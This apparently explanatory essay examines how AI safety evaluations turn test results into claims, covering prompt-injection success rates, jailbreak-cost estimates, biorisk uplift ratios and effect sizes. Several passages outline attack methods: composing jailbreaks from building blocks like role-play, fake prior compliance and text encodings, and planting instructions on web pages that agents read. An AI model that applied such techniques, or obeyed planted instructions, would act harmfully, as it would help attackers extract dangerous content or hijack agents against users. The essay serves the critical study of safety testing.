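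A clean result is also weak evidence for one low success rate over another. This test would find no successful attacks 88% of the time if attackers could succeed in one scenario in 1,000, and 94% of the time if they could succeed in one in 2,000, though the first rate means twice as many incidents.

A failed attack is stronger evidence of safety if it would have worked on a weaker model. In Kaur's example, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of what they were. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of safe models instead of 10%, a failure would lower the odds by only a third. Evaluators should therefore try their attacks on a model known to be vulnerable. Anthropic's results include such a check. The attacks broke Opus 4.8 in most scenarios when it had no safeguards, so the zero success rate is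 evidence that auto mode stops attacks of this kind.

The 2.3% bound applies only to scenarios like the ones in the test. Suppose an attack works whenever a web page uses a certain format, and none of the 129 scenarios contains that format. The test would miss the attack, however common the format is on real websites. As Kaur points out, no number of clean results bounds the real-world rate unless we assume the test resembles real use.

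Anthropic's card gives reasons why real attackers might do worse or better than those in its tests. Attackers in the adaptive tests could practise on the test scenarios and try many times, while outsiders usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection with each attempt. But Anthropic also warns that a model may resist familiar attacks and fail against new ones. Anthropic calls the browser test adaptive, but the scenarios already contained the attacks, so it isn't clear how far the attackers could adjust them to auto mode. When it published the card, Anthropic was still setting up a programme to reward people who break the newest model.

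Outside the browser test, the automated attacker still succeeded at prompt injection with filters on, at least once in 4 of 40 coding scenarios and in 1 of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer's graphical interface. The safeguards for Opus 5 therefore leave gaps that a persistent attacker can find. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of these scenarios, compared with ten in the browser test, so the results don't show that browsers are safer.

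### The cost of a working attack

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* how FAR.AI arrived at the jailbreak costs on its July 2026 leaderboard. They collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, such as role-play, fake examples of earlier compliance and text encodings, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. They tried 1,000 randomly chosen combinations on four models. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking.

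The testers found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

None of the 1,000 combinations worked, so the testers used the rule of three and calculated the cost as if three had. Timm and colleagues conclude with 95% confidence that an attacker would have to spend at least $14,200 to find a universal jailbreak, if one exists. That claim is too strong, because the calculation gives a lower bound on the average cost, and a lucky attacker would pay less. If three in every 1,000 combinations worked, which is the highest rate the bound allows, one in ten attackers searching at random would find a jailbreak within 35 combinations, for about $1,500.

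The bound also holds only for random search, in which the attacker learns nothing from failures. An experienced red-teamer put together 500 combinations from the same building blocks. Of these, 77% were universal jailbreaks for Grok and 46% for Gemini, compared with 6.3% and 1.8% of the random combinations. None worked on Fable 5 or Sol, which is further evidence for their safeguards. But FAR.AI didn't test adaptive methods, which it describes as more expensive and particularly effective against the most robust models. The test therefore can't establish whether an attacker using those methods would spend more or less than $14,000 to find a jailbreak.

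The same $14,200 appears wherever random search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini on biological weapons. It reflects how much the testers tried, so we can't use it to rank Fable 5 against Sol or to conclude that all four models are equally secure in biology.

The estimated cost of a successful attack depends on how it is calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives $24 for a jailbreak of Grok in the cyber domain. The technical report estimates $206 for an attacker who tries combinations one at a time, screens each on eight requests, and stops after confirming one on about a hundred. Without the screening, the estimate is $954. All of these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools. The models ranked in the same order at every setting the testers tried, so the leaderboard supports the claim that Grok was easier to break than Gemini by this method,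 but not that a criminal can buy a jailbreak for the listed price.

### From a success rate to incidents

To estimate the harm that attacks cause, one needs at least four quantities:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{exposure}\times\text{share attacked}\times\text{success rate}\times\text{harm per success}$$

Exposure is the number of sessions in which an attack could reach the model. Leaving out the last factor gives the expected number of incidents.

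Suppose an AI agent handles 1,000,000 sessions a day in which it reads web pages or emails from strangers, and one session in 10,000 contains a planted instruction. Both figures are invented. The agent would then meet 100 attacks a day. If 0.2% of them succeeded, which was the single-attempt rate against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, one attack would succeed every five days on average.

| Change to the example | Average number of incidents |
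|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5 days |
| Success rate falls to 0.1% | 1 in 10 days |
| Attackers target 1 session in 100 | 20 a day |
| Attackers target 1 session in 1,000,000 | 1 in 500 days |

A developer can count its sessions, but no ASR gives the share of them that are attacked or the harm per successful attack. Even the 0.2% fits the example only if the planted instructions are about as effective as those in the benchmark, which Gray Swan and its partners selected because they worked on several models. Ordinary attackers may write less effective instructions, or may test theirs on the agent first.

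Researchers have little data on whether the harmful prompts used in safety tests resemble real attacks. Kaur compared two widely used sets of these prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But the queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show whether the prompts resemble real attacks. Testing that would require a large public collection of real attacks, and Kaur knows of none.

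An average can also hide how incidents cluster. Anthropic notes that one instruction on a public web page can compromise every agent that reads it. If all 100 attacks on a given day come from the same page, they may all succeed or all fail. The average would still be one incident every five days, but the incidents would affect 100 users at once, about every 500 days.

The factors also affect each other, because attackers choose their targets. If a developer halves its model's ASR, some attackers may give up and others may turn to a weaker model. Incidents involving the improved model could then fall by more than half, while the total across all models hardly changes.

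The harm per success varies widely. An agent that forwards an unimportant email and one that empties a bank account each count as one success in an ASR. With jailbreaks, a successful attack may yield a useless answer. Timm and colleagues required responses specific enough for an expert to check, but didn't test whether they were correct. They cite earlier research in which jailbroken models gave worse answers, and a newer study in which this loss of quality disappeared as models became more capable, so defenders shouldn't rely on bad answers for protection. Even with a correct answer, an attacker still needs materials, skill and time to do harm. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) treats attack success as only one way to measure harmfulness, and adds that people may judge the same content differently across languages and cultures.

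### What a single success proves

A high ASR still proves that a weakness exists, even if the sample of attacks isn't representative. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, helped analyse Gray Swan's competition with 13 models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants found at least one successful attack on every model. Because participants chose their own attacks, the results don't reliably show how often criminals succeed. But one reproducible success is enough to refute the claim that a model is immune.

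Kaur's formulas show how proving that a model can give a harmful answer differs from measuring how often it does. Suppose that a model gives one harmful answer across 520 independent prompts. This proves that it can give such an answer, which disproves any claim that it is perfectly safe. But if its true rate is either 1% or 0.5%, the result favours the lower rate by almost seven to one, because at 1% an evaluator would expect about five harmful answers.

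A high ASR also shows that the weakness is easy to find with the method used. When 63 of 1,000 random combinations break Grok 4.5, an attacker with the same tools needs no skill and little luck. A test like Cisco's, which leaves out filters, proves the weakness only in the underlying model. A company's filters may block the attack, although a determined attacker may get past those too.

Attackers can also reuse a successful attack on other models. In tests after the competition, CAISI and its partners found that attacks that succeeded on more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. A rare success against a well-defended model can therefore matter most to users of weaker models.

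## What does an uplift ratio compare?

A jailbreak gives an attacker an advantage only if the model's help is better than what the attacker could get without the model. Uplift measures this advantage by comparing people who have the model with people who have only a stated alternative. In most trials the alternative is the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) justifies this choice by saying that the internet is the most easily accessible source of help for people without a model.

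Few developers had reported uplift trials for weapons by mid-2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) lists a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic.

### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published that trial in May 2025 with the language model Claude Opus 4. Groups of 8 to 10 outside contractors had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans with a rubric that awarded points for each key step.

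On average, the control group scored 25% ± 13, the group with the smaller model Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11, and the group with Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13. Anthropic divided each model group's score by the control group's and reported an uplift of 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 2.53× for Opus 4.

Anthropic had also set two thresholds. Uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable, and 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered it too close to rule out a dangerous level of help. This was part of why Anthropic released the model with stronger protections.

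That caution was reasonable, because the ratio is very imprecise. Anthropic doesn't say what "± 13" means. If it is a 95% confidence interval for each average, the interval for the ratio is about 1.4 to 4.4. If it is the standard deviation of individual scores in groups of nine, the interval is about 1.7 to 3.8. A ratio of 2.8 is well inside both intervals.

The ratio also depends on what the model is compared with. If the comparison is with Sonnet 4 instead of the internet, the uplift from Opus 4 is 63/42, or 1.5×. This figure is more relevant for an attacker who already has something like Sonnet 4, but it may be somewhat too high because the Sonnet group used an earlier and probably weaker version of that model.

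### Ratio, difference and odds ratio

To see what "2.5×" means, it helps to pretend that 25% and 63% are success rates. Of 1,000 people with the internet, 250 would succeed. With the model, 630 would. There are three common ways to express this gain:

- The ratio is 630/250, or 2.5.
- The difference is 38 percentage points, or 380 additional successes per 1,000 people.
- The odds ratio compares the number of successes per failure. With the model this is 630/370, or 1.70, and without it 250/750, or 0.33. Dividing the first by the second gives 5.1.

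As with attack-success rates, the ratio changes if one counts failures instead. Failures fall from 750 to 370, so people with the model are about half as likely to fail. The odds ratio, 5.1, is the easiest of the three to misread. A reader who took it to mean "five times as likely to succeed" would conclude that Opus 4 had crossed Anthropic's upper threshold.

The same ratio can also describe very different gains:

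| Success without the model | Success with the model | Ratio | Difference | Odds ratio | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 1.5 points | 2.5 | falls from 99% to 97.5% |
| 10% | 25% | 2.5 | 15 points | 3.0 | falls from 90% to 75% |
| 25% | 63% | 2.5 | 38 points | 5.1 | falls from 75% to 37% |
| 40% | 100% | 2.5 | 60 points | infinite | falls from 60% to 0% |

In the first row, 15 more people in 1,000 succeed with the model than without it, and nearly everyone still fails. In the last row, everyone succeeds with the model. A reader who sees only "2.5×" can't tell which of these happened.

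The difference is the best measure of additional successes. The odds ratio has no upper limit, which makes it convenient for statistical models that cover groups with different baselines (control group results). When success is rare in both groups, the odds ratio is almost equal to the ordinary ratio, as in the first row.

### A threshold of 125%

Five times the control group's score of 25% is 125%. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, asked whether a model would have to reach that score to cross Anthropic's upper threshold of 5×. Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores, so they allowed that this could make sense if scores can exceed 100%. If 100% is the maximum, the largest possible ratio in this trial was 4×, and even a model that led every participant to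 a perfect plan would have been below the threshold.

Anthropic also stated the upper threshold as a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, without a definition. If raw uplift means the difference between the two scores, the model group would have needed 105%. Ho and Berg suggest that it may instead be the difference divided by the model group's score:

$$\text{raw uplift} = \frac{\text{score with model} - \text{control score}}{\text{score with model}}$$

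This equals 0.8 exactly when the score with the model is five times the control score. On that reading, the two versions of the threshold are identical, and neither can be met if the control score is 25%.

When Anthropic described the trial again in September 2025, it called such trials imperfect proxies for the real world but didn't address the ceiling or give the range of scores. The problem may have come from the choice of threshold. Anthropic wrote in the system card that written trials are much weaker proxies than real-world scenarios, but that it adopted "a similar uplift threshold" for them anyway, to be conservative. A small probability can increase fivefold, for example from 0.1% to 0.5%, but a score that starts at 25% can't, because it would have to reach 125%.

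The lower threshold, 2.8×, could have failed in the same way. At a baseline of 25%, the model group needs to score 70% to reach it. If the control group had scored more than 36%, the model group would have needed more than 100%, so in a trial with more capable participants, any model might have stayed below the threshold.

Close to a threshold, a small change in the control group's score matters more than an equal change in the model group's. The participants with Opus 4 scored 63% and the control group scored 25%. The Opus 4 group would have needed 7 more points to bring the ratio to 2.8×, but it would also have been 2.8× if the control group had scored 2.5 points lower. In a group of 8 to 10 people, one or two weaker plans are enough to lower the average by that much.

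### More time for both groups

In a later trial, Anthropic asked PhD-level experts to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus that is hard to make. Before the trial of Claude Opus 4.5, the company registered that an uplift of more than 2× would be an important signal. Participants with Opus 4.5 scored 0.668, or 1.97× their control group's score. In the earlier trial of Opus 4 on this task, participants with the model scored 0.498, or 1.82× their control group's score.

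These ratios imply control scores of about 0.34 and 0.27. The newer control group did better because everyone in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, compared with two in the Opus 4 trial. Uplift grew by about half, from 22 to 33 points, when measured as the difference between the model group and the control group, but by only 8% when measured as a ratio.

Anthropic was right to compare each model group with its own control group, since the extra days helped both groups. But Opus 4.5's ratio of 1.97× is not meaningfully below the 2× threshold. It would have crossed the threshold if its control group of 11 people had scored half a point lower.

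The model group's score was uncertain too. In the card for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gives the average score with Opus 4.5 as 0.61 instead of 0.668. With the same control score, the ratio would fall from 1.97× to 1.80×, about the same as for Opus 4.

### Why rubric points don't support ratios

The 25% in the Opus 4 planning trial is an average rubric score, not the share of participants who succeeded. According to Anthropic, every participant made critical errors. If one such error makes a plan unworkable, the success rate was 0% in every group, and the ratio of success rates would be 0/0, which is undefined.

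A ratio of scores makes sense only if zero on the scale means none of the thing measured and each point stands for the same amount of it. Weight in kilograms meets both conditions. Temperature in Celsius doesn't meet the first, so 20 degrees isn't twice as warm as 10.

Rubrics can fail the first condition by awarding points that everybody gets. If 15 of 100 rubric points are for general knowledge that any participant can find online, removing them changes the scores from 25 and 63 to 10 and 48 out of 85. The ratio nearly doubles, from 2.5× to 4.8×. If the graders instead added 25 points that everybody earns, the ratio would fall to 1.8×. The participants' plans are the same in all three cases, and the gap between the groups stays at 38 points.

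The second condition fails if some points are much harder to earn than others, or matter more. A rubric might have a design part, on which controls score 40% and model users 60%, and a production part, on which they score 10% and 66%. With equal weights, the totals are 25% and 63%, a ratio of 2.5×. The ratio is 1.9× if design counts for three quarters of the total, and 3.7× if production counts for three quarters. The same plans could therefore fall below or above a threshold of 2.8×, depending on the weights.

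Graders revise their rubrics. The 1.53× uplift that Anthropic reports for an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, is based on an updated version of Deloitte's rubric. Without seeing the rubric, outsiders can't tell how much such changes would affect any of these ratios.

### From multiples to critical failures

The trials with virus protocols also counted critical failures, errors that would each probably make the protocol useless. These could occur at 18 places in the protocol. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic set a second threshold of fewer than 4.5 critical failures on average, and participants with the model averaged 5.8. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic no longer listed the 2× threshold and lowered the limit for critical failures to 1.8, a limit it considered closer to the obstacles people face when carrying out a protocol.

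The card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, reports the next round. Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs but no experience in weapons or defence 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Six had only the internet, ten had Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview without its safeguards. The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the Opus 4.6 group. No participant produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt contained two critical failures.

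Mythos Preview would have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set for Opus 4.5, but it was far from the one that applied to it. The stricter threshold is easier to defend, because a protocol with four fatal errors is still useless to anyone who can't find and correct them. But readers comparing verdicts across system cards need to know that the threshold changed.

The average number of failures is a poor guide to how many protocols would work. If each of the 18 critical points were equally hard and independent of the others, about 0.03% of protocols would have no failures at an average of 6.6, and 0.7% would have none at an average of 4.3. The average would fall by a third while the share of flawless protocols rose about 27-fold. At an average of 1.8, that share would be 15%. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows how critical failures can decline steadily while the share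 of working protocols rises much faster.

Counting failures gives the scale a meaningful zero, but the ratio still depends on whether we compare failures or successes. The control group's results appear in a chart, and an unofficial wiki page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, puts them at 11.6 critical failures. If that is right, people without the model made 2.7 times as many critical failures as those with it. In the same results, the model group got 13.7 of the 18 critical points right and the control group got 6.4, a ratio of 2.1×.

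The rubric scores for Mythos Preview give a ratio similar to Opus 4's, but this doesn't show that uplift stayed the same over the year. According to *Section 2*, another unofficial summary of the card, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for five runs in which the model wrote the protocol by itself. The resulting ratio of 2.5× therefore doesn't measure how much the model helps people. The task was also different, and these controls were trained biologists, whereas Anthropic's concern in the Opus 4 trial was people with basic technical backgrounds.

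The limit of 1.8 critical failures applies only to people who have the model, so it tests whether they can write a nearly workable protocol, not how much the model contributed. If specialists can stay below 1.8 with the internet alone, a model could cross the threshold without providing any uplift. Both the group's ability and the model's contribution matter for safety, so a report should give the control group's failures next to the model group's.

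### Uplift without a control group

Some results that developers call uplift come from tests with no comparison group. In another Mythos Preview trial, ten biologists used the model to plan a biological catastrophe, and Anthropic asked graders to judge whether it had substantially helped, but no group worked without the model. Experts who tried to break the model's limits also rated its uplift from 0 to 4. A 2 means that it saves an expert meaningful time, and a 4 means that it offers insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. These ratings are ranks, so a 4 means more uplift than a 2 but doesn't mean twice as much.

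The June 2026 card *Claude Fable 5*, which also covers Claude Mythos 5, reports "significant uplift" in its chemistry tests over non-experts who had only the internet, but its summary of those results gives no ratio. In a separate exercise, pairs made up of a biologist and an expert in using language models spent 16 hours on a strategy to protect crops against an engineered pathogen. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. If a working day is eight hours, the pairs were 20 to 48 times as fast as the graders' estimate. This ratio compares a measured time with an estimated one, because nobody did the work without AI.

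The same is true when people estimate their own gains. Anthropic asked 18 of its technical staff how much Opus 4.5 improved their productivity. The median answer was 100%, or twice as much work, and the mean was 220%, or 3.2 times as much. Anthropic had set the threshold at a median of 3×, so the model stayed below it, but it would have been above a threshold of 3× for the mean. The median is a good choice because a few very high estimates can pull up the mean, but neither figure shows what these people would have achieved without the model.

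Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 again reports ratings. Biology experts gave the model a median uplift of 2. Two chemistry experts rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a 0. This time, the crop exercise compared generalists with specialists, all of whom had the model. Specialists scored marginally higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of submission apart. This suggests that the model makes up for much of the expertise generalists lack, but the exercise can't show how much because no teams worked without the model.

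*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that these evaluations may involve fewer than ten experts, only three of them for chemistry. With ratings of 3, 3 and 0, the choice of a single chemist could change the result considerably.

### From a trial to the real world

An uplift ratio supports a claim only about the people, task and alternative that were tested. In the Opus 4 test, contractors with two days and the unprotected model earned about 2.5 times as many rubric points for a written plan as contractors with only the internet. This does not show that the model makes a biological attack 2.5 times as likely, and Anthropic was unsure how uplift in a test translates into uplift in the real world.

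The main difficulty is that an attack requires more than a plan. Imagine 1,000 people who want to build a weapon, of whom 250 could write a sound plan with the internet and 630 could with a model. Only ten of the 1,000 have the laboratory skills to carry out a plan. They are trained biologists, so nine of them could write one without the model, and the tenth could with it. The model therefore increases the number of people who can plan the weapon by a factor of 2.5, but it increases the number who can both plan and build it by only 11%, from nine to ten.

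The real factor could also be larger. If an attack had four independent stages and the model multiplied the chance of success at each by 2.5, it would multiply the chance of completing all four by about 39. A model might also lead more people to attempt an attack. Laboratory trials can test whether a model helps with physical work, but Ho and Berg point out that these trials may overestimate uplift if the researchers provide equipment that an attacker would struggle to get, and underestimate it if participants have less time and determination than a real attacker.

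Even someone who knew the real-world factor would need the baseline to work out the additional risk. Multiplying an annual probability of one in a million by 2.5 adds 1.5 in a million. At a baseline of one in a hundred, the same factor adds 1.5 percentage points, which is ten thousand times as much.

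## What does an effect size show, and how do small studies distort it?

An effect size measures how much groups differ. In Anthropic's planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 38 points more than people with only the internet, so the effect size was 38 points.

Statistical significance is a separate matter. A result is significant, by the usual convention, if a difference at least as large would turn up in fewer than 5% of repetitions when the model in fact makes no difference. For two groups of $n$ people each, the standard test computes

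$$t=\frac{\text{difference between the averages}}{\text{standard deviation}\times\sqrt{2/n}}$$

and counts the result as significant if $t$ is beyond about 2 in either direction. The standard deviation is the spread of the individual scores, roughly their typical distance from the average. If it is 20 points, a gain of 1 point is significant with 10,000 people per group ($t$ = 3.5), and a gain of 10 points is not significant with 20 people per group ($t$ = 1.6). Someone who reads "significant" as "large" would get these two results the wrong way round.

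### Raw and standardised effects

A raw effect size is in the units of the outcome, such as points on a rubric, percentage points or hours saved. A standardised one is in units of spread. The most common is Cohen's d, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen:

$$d=\frac{\text{average with the model}-\text{average without it}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

A 10-point gain is a d of 1.0 if the scores have a standard deviation of 10, and a d of 0.4 if they have a standard deviation of 25. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with the model outscores a randomly chosen person without it 76% of the time in the first case and 61% in the second.

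The spread depends largely on who takes part. PhD biologists with similar training will score close together, while a group that runs from school leavers to professors will not. A model that adds exactly ten points to everyone's score could have a d of 1.0 among the biologists and 0.4 in the mixed group. It helped both groups equally, but d is smaller in the mixed group because its members' scores vary more.

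Unreliable measurement also lowers d, as *Clarifying the reliability paradox* describes. If people's real skill has a standard deviation of 10 points and careless grading adds random errors of the same size, the scores have a standard deviation of about 14, and a d of 1.0 falls to 0.7.

Researchers accept these problems mainly because standardising lets them combine studies that used different scales. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. Five used 5-point scales, one used a 101-point scale, and one counted how often people complied. None reported standardised effects, so Hölbling and colleagues calculated them from the published averages and spreads. The pooled difference was 0.02 standard deviations, practically zero. But results varied between studies far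 more than chance would explain, so the average doesn't mean that AI and humans were equally persuasive in each one.

### "Small", "medium" and "large"

Cohen proposed calling a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Effect Size FAQ's *Cohen’s effect sizes* (2022) calls these cut-offs somewhat arbitrary, because a small effect in one setting can matter more than a large one in another. East Carolina University's *Cohen’s Conventions for Small, Medium, and Large Effects* gives a standard cautionary example, a trial of daily aspirin against heart attacks. The correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was 0.034, well under Cohen's cut-off of 0.10 for a small correlation.

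Cohen's labels are also inconsistent with each other. He set the threshold for "large" at 0.8 for d and 0.50 for correlations. But with two equal groups, a d of 0.8 is equivalent to a correlation of 0.37, so the same result is "large" when reported as d and "medium" when reported as a correlation. In *Avoid Cohen's 'Small', 'Medium', and 'Large' for Power Analysis*, Correll, Mellinger and colleagues (2020) object that the labels are both arbitrary and inconsistent.

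In a safety test, labels such as "small" and "large" for effect sizes can be badly misleading. If a model takes one participant in a hundred from 20 points to a perfect 100 and does nothing for the other 99, the average rises by 0.8 points. With a standard deviation of 15 points, d is about 0.05, too low to count even as small, yet one person in a hundred now has a complete plan. Another model might score a d of 1.5 by helping everyone write a tidier plan that still contains the same fatal mistake. Danger depends on what people can do at the top of the scale and what happens if they do it, which d doesn't measure.

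### Why significant results from small samples are too large

Suppose a model's true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, and a team tests it with 20 people per group. The standard error of d is then about $\sqrt{2/20}$, or 0.32, and a result has to reach 0.64, roughly twice that, to be significant. Any significant result in the right direction therefore overstates the true effect at least threefold. An accurate estimate of 0.2 would not have been significant.

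| People per group | Smallest significant effect | Chance of a significant result | Average overstatement if significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.64 | 9% | about 4 times |
| 33 | 0.49 | 13% | 3.1 times |
| 100 | 0.28 | 29% | 1.8 times |
| 394 | 0.14 | 80% | 1.1 times |

The row for 33 people comes from Altoè, Bertoldo and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis*. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, had already used "exaggeration ratio" for the average overstatement and "sign error" for the chance that a significant result points the wrong way. With 20 people per group, about one significant result in 20 would wrongly suggest that the model makes people worse.

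The exaggeration comes from selecting significant results, not from the small sample alone. If 100 teams ran the trial and all published, their estimates would vary widely but average 0.2. If only the significant estimates were published, the positive ones would average about four times too high. Altoè and colleagues cite a large psychology replication project that fits this pattern. The average effect size was 0.403 in the original studies and 0.197 in the replications.

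*Sample size critically shapes the reliability of EEG case–control findings in psychiatry* looks at the same problem in brain recordings. In samples of 30, 98.6% of the significant features had effects more than five times as large as in the full dataset. This figure can't be compared directly with the table because it measures effects by the share of variance explained, which grows with roughly the square of d. A fivefold difference on that measure is a little over twofold in d.

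A stricter significance threshold makes the exaggeration worse, as *The relation between statistical power and inference in fMRI* points out for brain imaging. The *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* set the threshold for new causal claims at 0.005 instead of 0.05. With 20 people per group, this raises the smallest observed effect that counts as significant from 0.64 to 0.94, nearly five times the true effect. The stricter rule prevents false alarms, but it only makes sense if samples are larger or readers see all estimates, significant or not.

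Whether a sample is small depends on the size of the effect. Gelman and Carlin discuss a survey of nearly 3,000 people in which the most attractive parents had daughters 8 percentage points more often than other parents, a significant difference. Most known influences on the sex ratio change it by about 1 point or less. If the true difference were a full point, a significant result from this survey would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. Nine people per group can be enough to detect a very large effect. With groups of that size, the smallest significant difference is about 1 standard deviation, and the 38-point gain with Opus 4 was between 2 and 3 standard deviations, depending on what Anthropic's "±" stands for.

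The calculation needs a plausible true effect, and Gelman and Carlin insist that it come from outside the study, because a small study's own estimate may already be inflated. Hardly anyone has such a figure for how much a new AI model helps people. Lakens (2025) notes with some surprise that Gelman has since described these calculations as mainly of rhetorical value and said he wouldn't use them in practice. They are still a good reason to distrust a striking result from 20 people, even if they can't correct it.

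### OpenAI's 2024 study of GPT-4

In January 2024, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The study tested GPT-4, which is long obsolete, so the result is of little use for judging current models, but the dispute about its statistics is still instructive.

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. In each group, 25 people had only the internet and 25 also had GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 got a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions. Everyone had five hours for five research tasks, one for each stage from idea to release. Graders who didn't know which participants had used the model scored the answers for accuracy from 1 to 10. Experts with GPT-4 averaged 0.88 points more than experts without it, and students 0.25 points more.

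OpenAI tested each outcome, task and group separately and applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Without a correction, a team that runs 20 independent tests on a useless model has a 64% chance of at least one "significant" result. After the correction, none of OpenAI's differences was significant, and the company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". According to a footnote, the difference would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only total accuracy.

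Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University, called the correction unnecessary. In his view, it is meant for researchers who make many comparisons without a prior hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. He also stressed that a non-significant result doesn't prove there is no effect.

Marcus is right on the second point. The first depends on whether total accuracy was the main outcome before anyone saw the data. If it was, one test was enough, but some correction was needed if someone picked it afterwards from five outcomes and two groups. Two of his supporting arguments are weaker. He notes that experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, which would happen by chance only once in 32 times if the tasks were independent, but the same 50 people did all five. He also points out that four of 25 experts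 with GPT-4 reached the high-score mark on one task, compared with one of 25 without it, but an exact test gives p = 0.35 for that difference.

The correction made real effects harder to detect in such a small study. With 25 people per arm, OpenAI's one-sided test needs a difference of 0.47 standard deviations to reach significance without correction. Correcting for ten tests, for example, would raise that to 0.76, and the true effect would have to be about 1 standard deviation for an 80% chance of detection. OpenAI acknowledged that it could detect only very large effects. It also wrote that missing a real danger may be much worse here than raising a false alarm, which is an argument against relying on a test designed to prevent false alarms.

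Reporting a confidence interval would have avoided most of the argument. If the experts' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure), the interval for their gain would run from about 0 to 1.7 points. The description "at most mild" would then be justified only if a gain of 1.7 points out of ten is mild, and OpenAI said nobody yet knew what size of gain would be dangerous.

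Walsh (2024), writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought the conclusion might also be overstated because the study tested access to information, not the making of a threat. He also noted that participants who missed an early step got no credit for later ones. Someone who made one early mistake could therefore score about as low as someone who knew nothing. A gain in the average can come from a few people getting past an early obstacle or from many people adding details, and these have different implications for risk.

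The research organisation RAND published a similar study that month, in which 15 teams of three planned an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists the study's result as no significant uplift, with p = 0.64. According to Walsh, RAND concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor. A study of 15 teams is too small to support that conclusion, whatever its p-value.

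### Persuasion measured in points

A much larger set of experiments shows what a well-reported effect size looks like. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) registered four experiments before collecting data and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A computer randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader or an AI that chatted about something non-political. Nobody told them whether their partner was human.

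| Human persuaders | Shift compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead over them (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |

The AI shifted agreement by about 13 points, so its effect is 13, 8 or 5 points depending on the comparison group. Hackenburg and colleagues call these percentage points, but they are points on the agreement scale, so an effect of 13 doesn't mean that 13% of people changed sides. The paper separately reports that 48% of participants who started out opposed ended up in favour after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the kind of persuader.

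The AI normally answered within a second, with messages of almost 300 words. When the researchers held it to the debaters' pace and length, the estimated difference in performance between it and debaters who had trained against it was zero, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6 points. This result is non-significant but still supports a conclusion, because the interval is narrow enough to rule out a lead of more than about 2 points either way. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from how much it can write in the time available.

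In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The abstract describes the AI as more than three times as effective. The gap of 14.7 pence is fairly precise, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1, but the ratio isn't, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the gap stayed at 14.7 pence, the ratio would be about 11 at the low end of that range and 2.3 at the high end.

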